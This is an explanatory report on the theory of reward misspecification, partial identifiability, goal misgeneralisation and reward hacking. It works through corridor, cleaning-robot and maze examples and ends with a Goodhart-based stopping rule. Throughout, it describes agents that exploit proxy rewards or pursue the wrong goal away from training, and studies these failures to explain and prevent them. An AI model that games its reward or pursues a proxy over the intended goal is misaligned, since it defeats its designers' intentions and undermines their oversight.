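# When Two Reward Functions Agree Only on Situations Close to Training

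## What a reward function is and why agreement near training matters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment one step at a time, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. Training adjusts the agent to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. The reward function therefore has to express everything the designer wants from the agent, but the designer can check it only on the limited set of environments, behaviour and data that make up the training context.

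Two reward functions can agree on every situation close to training and disagree elsewhere. The designer then cannot tell from training results which of the two they have, and an agent that scores perfectly on one may fail completely on the other once circumstances change. The problem matters most in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In alignment, the function that would express what people want is rarely written down, so developers work with a substitute.

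### Policies, returns and visit counts

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines compactly. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to taking action a in state s and landing in state s′. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

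A policy at work in an environment produces a sequence of steps. The return of that sequence is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight in the return by 10%. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

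Value splits into a part that depends on the policy and a part that depends on the reward. Take any possible step, and add up the probability that the policy takes it at time 0, γ times the probability that it takes it at time 1, γ² times the probability for time 2, and so on. Doing this for every step gives the policy's visit counts (the technical name is occupancy measure): the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state, broken down here by the state that follows. With the rewards in a list of the same order, the value is the inner product of the two lists. That means multiplying matching entries and adding up:

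J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′)

where η stands for the visit counts of π. It follows that two reward functions R₁ and R₂ assign a policy values that differ by exactly the inner product of η with R₁ − R₂. A disagreement about some step counts in proportion to how often the policy takes that step. If the policy never takes it, the disagreement makes no difference to that policy's value, however large it is.

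Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a policy's regret as how far its value falls short of the best value any policy could achieve. Regret here means regret under the intended reward unless otherwise specified.

### A corridor with cheese at one end

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It can step left or right, and an episode (one run from start to finish) ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. A state records the positions of the agent and a piece of cheese. In every training episode, the cheese is in cell 5. Reward A, the intended one, gives 1 for reaching the cheese, while Reward B gives 1 for reaching cell 5.

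Let γ be 0.9. A policy that always steps right goes from cell 3 to cell 4 immediately, so that step has a visit count of 1. It goes from cell 4 to cell 5 one moment later, so that step has a visit count of 0.9. Only the second step has a nonzero reward, so the policy's value is 0.9 under both A and B. A policy that chooses each move by coin toss has a value of about 0.38 under either reward, so its regret is about 0.52. Every policy has the same value under A and B because the two rewards assign the same number to every step that can occur while the cheese is in cell 5.

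If the cheese is moved to cell 1, the best policy for B still walks right. It earns 0.9 under B but 0 under A, where walking left would have earned 0.9, so its regret under A is the largest possible with the cheese there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call an environment like this a distinguishing level, meaning one in which optimal pursuit of a proxy goal can be suboptimal under the true goal. A and B always differed on steps with the cheese in cell 1, but no policy visited those steps during training, so the difference added nothing to the inner product.

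Skalse and Abate assume for convenience that every state is reachable, and remark that one can remove any state that is not. Removing unreachable states is harmless when studying a single fixed environment. In the corridor, however, it would delete the only states on which A and B differ, making them the same function.

### Where a learned reward comes from

The designer of the corridor could write reward A down. For a robot that has to scramble an egg, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, observed, it is not clear how to write a suitable function of the robot's sensors at all. Their answer was to fit a reward function to human judgements. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. To turn the answers into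 numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the learned rewards summed over each clip. If the sums are equal, the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. If one sum is higher by 1, that clip's chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting each player's chance of winning. Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible.

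Only the difference between r₁ and r₂ affects the prediction. In a language model, the two clips become two responses to the same prompt, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that shifting all rewards by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged. This is harmless because the shift favours no response over another. Other changes are also harmless, such as potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each step for some function Φ and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The ambiguity between A and B matters because they favour walking in opposite directions when the cheese is in cell 1. More comparisons between training episodes would not distinguish them, since both predict the same answer to every such comparison.

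Developers still use this recipe for large systems. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an image generator whose preference reward is learned from large-scale human comparisons with a Bradley-Terry objective, with separate rubric scores to guard against exploitation of the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, uses an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels. The reward model scores responses that the policy writes during training, so its scores are based on comparisons that people made between other texts.

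Demonstrations are the other main source. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions follow from their goals. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, under which the demonstrator may take any action but takes better ones more often. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, apply the same framework to text generation. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. Everything in this decision process is known except the reward, which developers have to construct from data.

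Behaviour usually has more than one explanation. Someone who watches an expert repeatedly walk to cell 5, where the cheese always is, cannot tell whether the expert wants cheese or likes that end of the corridor. Skalse and Abate prove that under the standard behavioural models this ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. They also show that nobody can guarantee it will transfer safely to a new environment.

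### A wrong reward and a wrongly generalising policy

If an agent walks to cell 5 while the cheese is in cell 1, the designer may have fitted a reward to comparisons, ended up with B, and trained a policy that does exactly what B rewards. Alternatively, the designer may have used A and applied it correctly in every episode, but the policy learned to go right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the first case goal misspecification and the second goal misgeneralisation.

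Christiano and colleagues tried fitting their reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training. The model captured just part of the true reward, which became clear as the policy improved and visited different situations. In the game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same volley over and over.

The corridor example of a wrongly generalising policy is a simplified version of an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and navigated competently to the corner. In a second maze, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then tested it with a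 red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was correct in both cases, but the training mazes never separated the corner from the cheese, or the colour from the shape.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order and had trained alongside an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe the reward it was losing. An agent that stood still would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They count only the first case as a failure of goals, because there the agent kept its skills but applied them to the wrong task.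 Their definition requires only that the behaviour look like a good solution to some other task, not that the network contain any representation of a goal, and this report uses "behaves as if it pursued B" in that sense.

The two faults can produce the same behaviour but need opposite treatment. If the designer rewards the policy with A and the policy has only learned to go right, an episode with the cheese in cell 1 scores 0, and more training on such episodes pushes the policy towards the cheese. If the learned reward is B, the same episode scores 0.9, and more training reinforces the mistake. Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a related problem with the usual way of judging a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. A bad result may mean that the reward misses what people want or that the training algorithm failed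 to maximise a good reward. Even a good result covers only the test environment, and the policy may behave very differently in a slightly different one. Gleave therefore argues for comparing reward functions directly.

Such comparisons are relevant to both faults, since each requires two reward functions that match during training and differ afterwards. B can be either the function the designer fitted or the one that best describes what the policy does.

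### Local agreement as a working assumption

Practitioners already rely on this kind of limited agreement. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Schulman (2023), who led a team working on ChatGPT at OpenAI at the time, said that when the true objective is hard to compute, "we construct a locally-valid approximation and optimize that". He described the whole method as a chain of such approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get. According to Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a newsletter account of the talk, he defined over-optimisation as the point where optimising the proxy further stops improving the true objective and starts to harm it. The newsletter also notes that the loss functions in use have a theoretical justification for local optimisation,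 but developers apply them globally.

The training objective reflects this assumption. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers commonly maximise the learned reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model that training started from. The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This precaution makes sense if the learned reward is more reliable near the reference model than far from it.

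"Locally valid" has a clear meaning only once we specify which cases count as close to training, how to check agreement on them, and what a successful check justifies concluding. Distance in behaviour, distance in the environment and distance between the rewards need not go together. An agent that wanders left in the training corridor behaves unusually, but A and B still agree about every step it takes. If the cheese moves one cell, to cell 4, A and B give reward at different moments, but the best policy for B still picks up the cheese on its way and has no regret under A. If the cheese moves to cell 2, that policy gets none of the reward from A. Any test of agreement uses a finite sample, and it may compare scores, rankings or the resulting policies. Someone must then decide whether passing the test shows that B will do for a corridor where the cheese stays put, or that B is what the designer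 meant.

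## Reward functions that agree in every situation

Two reward functions are globally equivalent if they rank all policies the same way, so that whenever policy π₁ has a higher value than policy π₂ under one function, it also does under the other. Local agreement relaxes this requirement. Skalse and Abate also study a relation weaker than global equivalence, which requires only that the two functions share their optimal policies, meaning the policies that choose a best action in every state.

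Both relations concern a single environment with fixed transition probabilities and discount factor. "Global" refers to all policies in that environment, including bad ones, but not to other environments. Rewards A and B are globally equivalent in the training corridor, where the cheese is always in cell 5, but not in a corridor where the cheese is sometimes in cell 1.

Globally equivalent reward functions rank all policies the same way, so they share optimal policies. But two functions can share optimal policies and still rank other policies differently. For example, with the cheese still in cell 5, Reward C could give 1 for reaching cell 5 and 0.8 for reaching cell 1. The best move from every cell is to step right under both A and C. Even in cell 2, walking to cell 5 is worth 0.81 under C, slightly more than the 0.8 for stepping left. However, A and C rank the coin-toss policy and a policy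 that always walks left in opposite orders. The two policies' values are 0.38 and 0 under A, and 0.68 and 0.72 under C. Skalse and Abate prove that pairs like A and C exist in any environment larger than a single state with two actions.

The lower part of the ranking matters because training often stops before reaching an optimal policy. For this reason, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that preserving the entire ranking may be prudent. For example, a training run that improved on the coin-toss policy under C could end up always walking left, which is the worst result under A.

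### Changes that preserve the ranking

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking stays the same. Potential shaping also preserves the ranking, though less obviously. It came out of attempts to speed up training by adding rewards for progress. Such rewards can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

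In Klassen's simplified version of the problem, each move along a route costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move forward also earns a bonus of 3, moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 in total, and the agent can repeat this forever. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) solves this by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for each step. Klassen's example has no discounting (γ = 1), so if the potential rises by 3 with each move forward, a move back costs an extra 3. Moving forward and back then costs 2 in total, as it did without the bonus.

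The added terms cancel along any path. Arriving in a state adds its potential, and leaving it on the next step subtracts the same amount with the same discount. Only the two ends remain, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write in their formula for a path of T steps:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In the corridor, let the potential of cells 2, 3 and 4 be the cell number. Cells 1 and 5 have a potential of 0 because the episode ends there. With γ = 0.9, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 gains 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, and the step from cell 4 to cell 5 gains 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4. The discounted total is 0.6 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3, which is −Φ(3). Other completed paths from cell 3 have the same total:

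| Path | Added at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.6, −4 | −3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1.2, −2 | −3 |
| 3, 4, 3, 4, 5 | 0.6, −1.3, 0.6, −4 | −3 |

A path that never ends also loses 3, because discounting shrinks the last term towards 0. Every policy's value therefore falls by 3. Under A, with the cheese in cell 5, the value of always walking right drops from 0.9 to −2.1 and the value of always walking left drops from 0 to −3, so the gap between them is still 0.9.

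The potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends. If cells 1 and 5 kept their cell numbers as potentials, the path to the right would gain 1.05 and the path to the left would lose 2.19. With the cheese in cell 1, fetching it would be worth 0.9 − 2.19 = −1.29 under the altered version of A, while walking to cell 5 would be worth 1.05. The altered A would therefore have the same preference for the right-hand end that makes B fail.

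Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless for a similar reason, but only if the process never ends. In the corridor, adding 1 per step would raise the value of walking straight to the cheese to 2.8, but pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever would be worth 10.

Shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it can change how hard they are to learn. Klassen notes that a potential equal to the best achievable value from each state makes learning easy. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, warn that other potentials can make learning harder, so training on two equivalent rewards may produce different policies in practice.

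When an action has a random outcome, next-state redistribution moves reward between the possible next states without changing the expected reward of any action in any state. Suppose cell 4 has a slippery floor, so a step right reaches cell 5 with probability 80% and slides back to cell 3 with probability 20%. With the cheese in cell 5, A gives an expected reward of 0.8 for attempting the step. Let Reward D give nothing for reaching the cheese and 4 for sliding back. Its expected reward is 0.2 × 4, which is also 0.8, so every policy has the same value under D as under A. Redistribution can also change the reward for an impossible step, such as a jump from cell 2 to cell 5, by any amount.

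### Why no other changes do

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution turns one into the other.

This is because a policy's value is the inner product of its visit counts with the reward, and the visit counts must satisfy two sets of equations. First, for each state, the discounted number of departures equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of arrivals. Shaping relies on this balance, since the policy gains the potential on arrival and loses it on departure. Second, once the agent has chosen an action, the transition probabilities alone determine how often each next state follows, and redistribution relies on this. No other equations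 hold for the visit counts of all policies, so every reward change that adds the same amount to every policy's value is a combination of shaping and redistribution. The only other way to keep the order of policies is to multiply all the differences in value by the same positive factor.

Far more changes preserve only the optimal policies. Skalse and Abate describe them as choosing any new value for each state, then setting the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. For example, stepping left from cell 2 falls short by 0.81 under A and by only 0.01 under C.

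### Which changes survive in a different environment

Scaling and shaping preserve the ranking whatever the transition probabilities are. Shaping terms cancel along a path however likely the path is. Whether redistribution preserves the ranking depends on the probabilities. If someone dries the floor of cell 4, the agent never slides back, and Reward D gives 0 for everything that can happen. D then ranks all policies equally, while A still favours walking to the cheese. This is one reason a reward learned in one environment may fail in another.

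Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about the environment, potential shaping is the only kind of added term that is certain to leave the optimal policies unchanged. Jenner and colleagues show that this remains true for a designer who knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided that the agent could have separate actions for reaching separate next states. The two relations therefore coincide for added terms, because a term that preserves the optimal policies under all transition probabilities and for every original reward must be potential shaping, which preserves the whole ranking of policies.

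Shaping depends on the discount factor. If a designer shapes the corridor reward with γ = 0.9 but trains an agent with γ = 0.5, the path to the right loses 1.4 and the path to the left loses 2.2. With the cheese in cell 1, walking left to fetch it is worth 0.5 − 2.2 = −1.7, less than the −1.4 for walking right.

### What data can distinguish

A designer who learns a reward from data needs the learned reward to be globally equivalent to the intended one, or at least to share its optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues give a general way to check whether a kind of data can achieve this. They treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to the unlimited data the source would produce from it. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same cell if f(R₁) = f(R₂). These cells divide the set of all reward functions into the data source's invariance partition.

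A learner can use data to find the right cell, but no amount of data can distinguish between the functions in it, so the reward is only partially identifiable. This is harmless if all the functions in the cell give the same result in the intended use. If a designer needs the correct ranking of policies, each cell must lie inside a single global equivalence class.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt are the simplest case. Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding any function f(x) of the prompt x to the scores of all its answers leaves the predictions unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that the same holds for rankings of several answers. It also proves that adding f(x) leaves the optimal policy unchanged when training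 penalizes moving away from the reference model.

This shift is potential shaping. The prompt is the starting state and the answer ends the episode, so a potential of −f(x) for the prompt adds f(x) to the reward. Each cell therefore lies inside a global equivalence class, as long as the policy does not influence the prompt. In a conversation, an answer can affect what the user asks next. Adding f(x) at every turn would then favour answers that lead to prompts with a high f(x), which can change the ranking.

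The argument also assumes that the comparisons connect all the answers. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strong people's preferences are, points out that comparisons determine relative scores only for items linked by a chain of comparisons. Suppose that people compare poems only with poems and essays only with essays. Adding 10 to the score of every poem then changes no prediction about the data. If a prompt allows either form, the data do not determine whether to write a poem or an essay, and the cell is larger than the global equivalence class. A neural network will still score both, but their relative scores depend on how the network generalises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes the learned reward as underdetermined outside the coverage of the data.

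### What demonstrations leave open

The same cancellation occurs in demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert. The expert chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return achievable after that action and β measures how reliably the expert picks better actions. Shaping subtracts Φ(state) from the Q of every action in a state, so the probabilities don't change. In cell 3, with the cheese in cell 5, stepping right has a Q of 0.9 and stepping left has a Q of 0.729, because the agent can still turn round. With β = 10, the expert steps right 85% of the time. The shaping in the table above changes the Q values to −2.1 and −2.271, but the probability of stepping right is still 85%.

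Doubling the reward would raise that figure to 97%, so anyone who knows β can infer the scale of the reward from these demonstrations. Skalse and Abate prove that functions in the same cell differ only by shaping and redistribution, so this ambiguity is harmless in the expert's own environment. A wrong guess about β is also harmless, because it only rescales the learned reward, but they show that any other error in this model of the expert could change the ranking.

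Many studies use rewards that depend only on the state and the action, which leaves nothing to redistribute. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) therefore gives shaping as the only remaining ambiguity for a related kind of noisy expert, and traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on economic choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that the reward is also undetermined wherever the expert has zero probability of going.

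An expert who acts optimally may leave large parts of the environment unvisited. In the corridor, such an expert always walks from cell 3 to cell 5, so nobody sees what they would do in cell 2. A reward function that gives 1 for cell 5 and 0.95 for cell 1 explains this behaviour, since walking left from cell 3 would be worth only 0.855. But an agent that started in cell 2 would turn left under this reward and right under A. Skalse and colleagues describe the reward in unvisited states as nearly free. It only has to be low enough that leaving the expert's path never becomes attractive.

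With unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it, their results for a fixed environment, together with the theorem on rankings, compare as follows:

| Data | What can change without affecting the data | Is the ranking recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all possible clips | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with one potential for all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
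| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | At least the changes in the row above, and positive scaling | Not always |
| Boltzmann-rational choices in every state | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| All optimal actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | No, only the optimal policies |

Here "noisy" means that people choose between clips or episodes with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model. Noisy choices provide more information than error-free ones because mistakes are more common when two episodes have similar returns, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the returns are. Error-free choices show only the order of the returns. Suppose the worst, middle and best outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 under one reward function and 0, 2 and 3 under another. Both predict the same error-free choices. But a policy with an even chance of the best or the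 worst outcome is worth 1.5 under each, which is better than a guaranteed middle outcome under the first function and worse under the second. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy choices depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

They also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when neither kind is at least as informative as the other. In a fixed environment, though, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities, and no combination of data from the training corridor would distinguish A from B. Under the theory, this ambiguity counts as harmless, which is true as long as the cheese stays in cell 5.

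Real datasets are finite, so a learned reward may fall outside the right equivalence class. Jenner and Gleave looked for such errors by searching for the potential that makes a reward function as simple as possible. They first took a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 on a single square and disguised that reward by adding shaping, in one case with random potentials. The search recovered something close to the original. When they applied it to rewards learned from artificial comparisons and demonstrations based on the same kind of simple reward, the results remained noisy. In another test, a car had to climb out of a valley, and they used Boltzmann noise to generate comparisons between clips. An unlimited number of such comparisons would determine the reward of every possible step, but the learned reward still contained errors that potential shaping probably could not remove.

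## Agreement on policies close to the current one

Training usually changes a policy in small steps, so a designer might only require two reward functions to agree on policies close to the current one. If this agreement is exact, it extends to every policy in the environment, so the requirement is as strong as global equivalence even though it looks much weaker. If the agreement is only approximate, two reward functions can agree about most small changes to a policy and still have very different optimal policies.

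### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare reward functions on any chosen set of policies. Two functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies the same way. They are hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if they never rank two of those policies in opposite orders. They need not be equivalent, because one may give the same value to two policies when the other ranks one higher. A function that gives every policy in the set the same value is called trivial on that set, and it is unhackable with any other function.

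Usually one of the two functions is the intended reward and the other is a proxy that developers optimise in its place. If the pair is unhackable, no policy change that increases the proxy reward can decrease the intended reward.

Their main example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The intended reward is (1, 1, 1), which means 1 each for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. One proxy leaves out the kitchen and another leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen:

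| Rooms cleaned | Intended (1, 1, 1) | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable if the robot's choice is deterministic. When one set of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy, the difference is at least 1, and counting the kitchen, which the proxy ignores, can at most reduce that difference to zero.

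A proxy that ignores differences between rooms can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the rooms' true values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each at 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, although they are worth only 2.5.

Even the proxy (1, 1, 0) is hackable if policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. Under the proxy, the first policy is worth 1 and the second 0.9, but under the intended reward, the first is worth 1 and the second 1.9.

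The two policies in such a pair can be as close as we like. For example, if a robot cleans each room with a probability of 50%, raising the attic's probability by 1 percentage point and lowering the kitchen's by 2 increases the policy's value by 0.01 under the proxy but decreases it by 0.01 under the intended reward. The proxy still ranks the two policies in the wrong order if both changes are a thousand times smaller.

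### From a small neighbourhood to every policy

The same problem arises in every environment that Skalse, Howe and colleagues consider. They prove that any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on a set of policies are also equivalent on it if the set contains an open set. An open set contains, around each of its policies, every policy with slightly different action probabilities, and it can be extremely small. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's later summary of the paper, points out that the theorem covers the policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. It also covers the policies within any fixed margin of the best achievable value, so ignoring bad policies does not avoid the problem.

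Over the set of all policies, including those that can remember earlier steps, two non-trivial reward functions can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. The proof is short. If the pair is unhackable, some policy is the best under both functions and some policy is the worst under both. Suppose another policy, π, lies 40% of the way from worst to best under R₁ and 60% of the way under R₂. An agent could toss a coin at the start, then follow the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. This puts it at 50% under both functions, which is better than π under R₁ and worse under R₂, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must lie at the same percentage under both functions, which makes them equivalent.

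The proof for a small neighbourhood uses visit counts. The visit counts of all policies form a region with flat sides, which we call the feasible region. Switching from one policy to another changes the visit counts by some vector v, so the value under R₁ changes by the inner product v · R₁ and the value under R₂ changes by v · R₂. A feasible direction is any direction v can have.

Every policy in an open set takes every action with a positive probability, so it has some chance of visiting every state. Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that the visit counts of these policies therefore form an open region too, with room for a small step in every feasible direction. If some direction raised one value and lowered the other, a small enough step along it would give a hackable pair. For two linear functions that are not constant, no such direction exists only if one is a positive multiple of the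 other along every feasible direction:

v · R₂ = c × (v · R₁), with the same c > 0 for every v

R₁ and R₂ also rank any two policies in the environment the same way, however far apart the policies are. We can scale down the difference between the policies' visit counts until it fits in the small neighbourhood, where R₁ and R₂ agree. Scaling shrinks the value differences under R₁ and R₂ by the same factor and keeps their signs, so the agreement also holds for the original policies.

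The shrinking applies to visit counts, which mix differently from action probabilities. In the corridor, for example, one policy always walks left from cell 3 and another always walks right. The policy halfway between them in visit counts tosses a coin in cell 3 and then keeps going the same way. With the cheese in cell 5, this policy is worth 0.45 under A, halfway between the other two policies' values of 0 and 0.9. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives a policy that tosses a coin in every cell, which is worth 0.38.

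The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states, all reachable. A and B are equivalent in the training corridor only because the cheese never moves. If the cheese were in cell 1 in even one training episode in a thousand, the states where A and B differ would be reachable, and they would disagree about some small changes to any policy that takes every action with positive probability.

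The theorem also assumes exact agreement, which no finite test can establish. Suppose an agent can enter a hidden room only by taking three actions in a row, and its current policy takes each of them with a probability of 1%. It enters the room in one episode in a million. If the proxy wrongly gives a reward of 1,000 for entering, this adds only 0.001 to the current policy's value, ignoring discounting. A policy that always enters the room gets the full 1,000. Comparing the values of policies near the current one would in principle reveal the error, but only if the values were measured precisely enough.

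### The angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses an angle to measure how far two reward functions are from exact agreement. It treats each function as a list of numbers, or vector, and projects it onto the feasible directions, which removes the parts that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. The angle θ between the two projections is 0 exactly when the functions are globally equivalent.

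The angle θ also determines how often the functions disagree about a small random change in visit counts. Only the part of the change in the plane of the two projected rewards affects whether they disagree, and that part is equally likely to point in any direction within the plane. The directions on which they disagree form two wedges, each with an angle of θ. These wedges cover 2θ/360° of all directions, or θ/π with θ in radians. At 18 degrees, this is 10%.

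If a ball around the current visit counts fits inside the feasible region, the two reward functions disagree on the same share of directions from its centre, however small the ball is. For the cleaning robot, the angle between (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) is about 35 degrees, so they disagree on about 20% of directions. The angle between (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) is about 55 degrees, so they disagree on about 30%. Testing a few random changes can easily miss the disagreement. If the angle is 18 degrees, ten independent tests have a 35% chance of missing it.

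A short step in the wrong direction still does little harm, because it lowers the intended reward by at most the step's length times the length of the projected intended reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a more general bound for a proxy whose error is at most some increasing function of the distance from a base policy. If training can only reach policies within a certain distance, the proxy cannot overestimate any of them by more than the function's value at that distance. Developers still have to find such a function for a real reward model, which the paper treats as a separate empirical problem.

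Training moves the policy in directions the proxy rewards, rather than at random. A step straight along the projected proxy raises the value under the intended reward whenever θ is below 90 degrees. The gain is cos θ times the gain from an equally long step along the intended reward, or 95% of it at 18 degrees. If training could keep taking such steps forever, a small angle would be enough to make the proxy safe.

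### Trouble at the boundary

The policy cannot keep moving in the same direction forever because visit counts cannot fall below 0. Eventually it stops taking some action and reaches the boundary of the feasible region. To increase the proxy reward further, it has to move along the boundary, which may reduce the intended reward.

For example, suppose a robot first decides whether to clean the kitchen, which is worth 1 under both functions. At every later step it decides whether to play music, which is worth −0.1 under the intended reward and 0.1 under the proxy. With γ = 0.99, the later steps have a total visit count of 99. The angle between the two functions is only 11.4 degrees, so they disagree on about 6% of directions. If the robot starts with a probability of 50% for each choice and follows the steepest path up the proxy, the result is as follows:

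| Stage | Cleans | Plays music | Proxy value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 5.45 | −4.45 |
| Boundary | 100% | just over 50% | 5.96 | −3.96 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 100% | 100% | 10.90 | −8.90 |
| Best policy for the intended reward | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first the path leads mostly towards cleaning, which earns ten times as much per visit as music. Once the robot always cleans, only more music can increase the proxy, and each extra step of music makes the outcome worse.

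Karwowski and colleagues give a general explanation for Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, in reinforcement learning. Optimising the proxy reward follows a path that can hit many boundaries and turns when it does. At each turn, the value under the intended reward may start to fall. This risk grows as optimisation continues, because the path points further away from the proxy's own direction. A smaller angle between the proxy and intended rewards makes a fall less likely.

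To see how common this is, they generated grid, cliff-walk, tree and random environments, drew pairs of random reward functions, and used mixtures of each pair as proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the value under the intended reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. The figure depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it does not estimate how often real training goes wrong.

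The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the intended reward is at most θ. If the path has turned away from the proxy by an angle α, and α + θ is more than 90 degrees, then the next step lowers the value under at least one reward function that could be the intended one. Training should therefore stop as soon as

gain in proxy value / distance moved in visit counts < sin θ × length of the projected proxy

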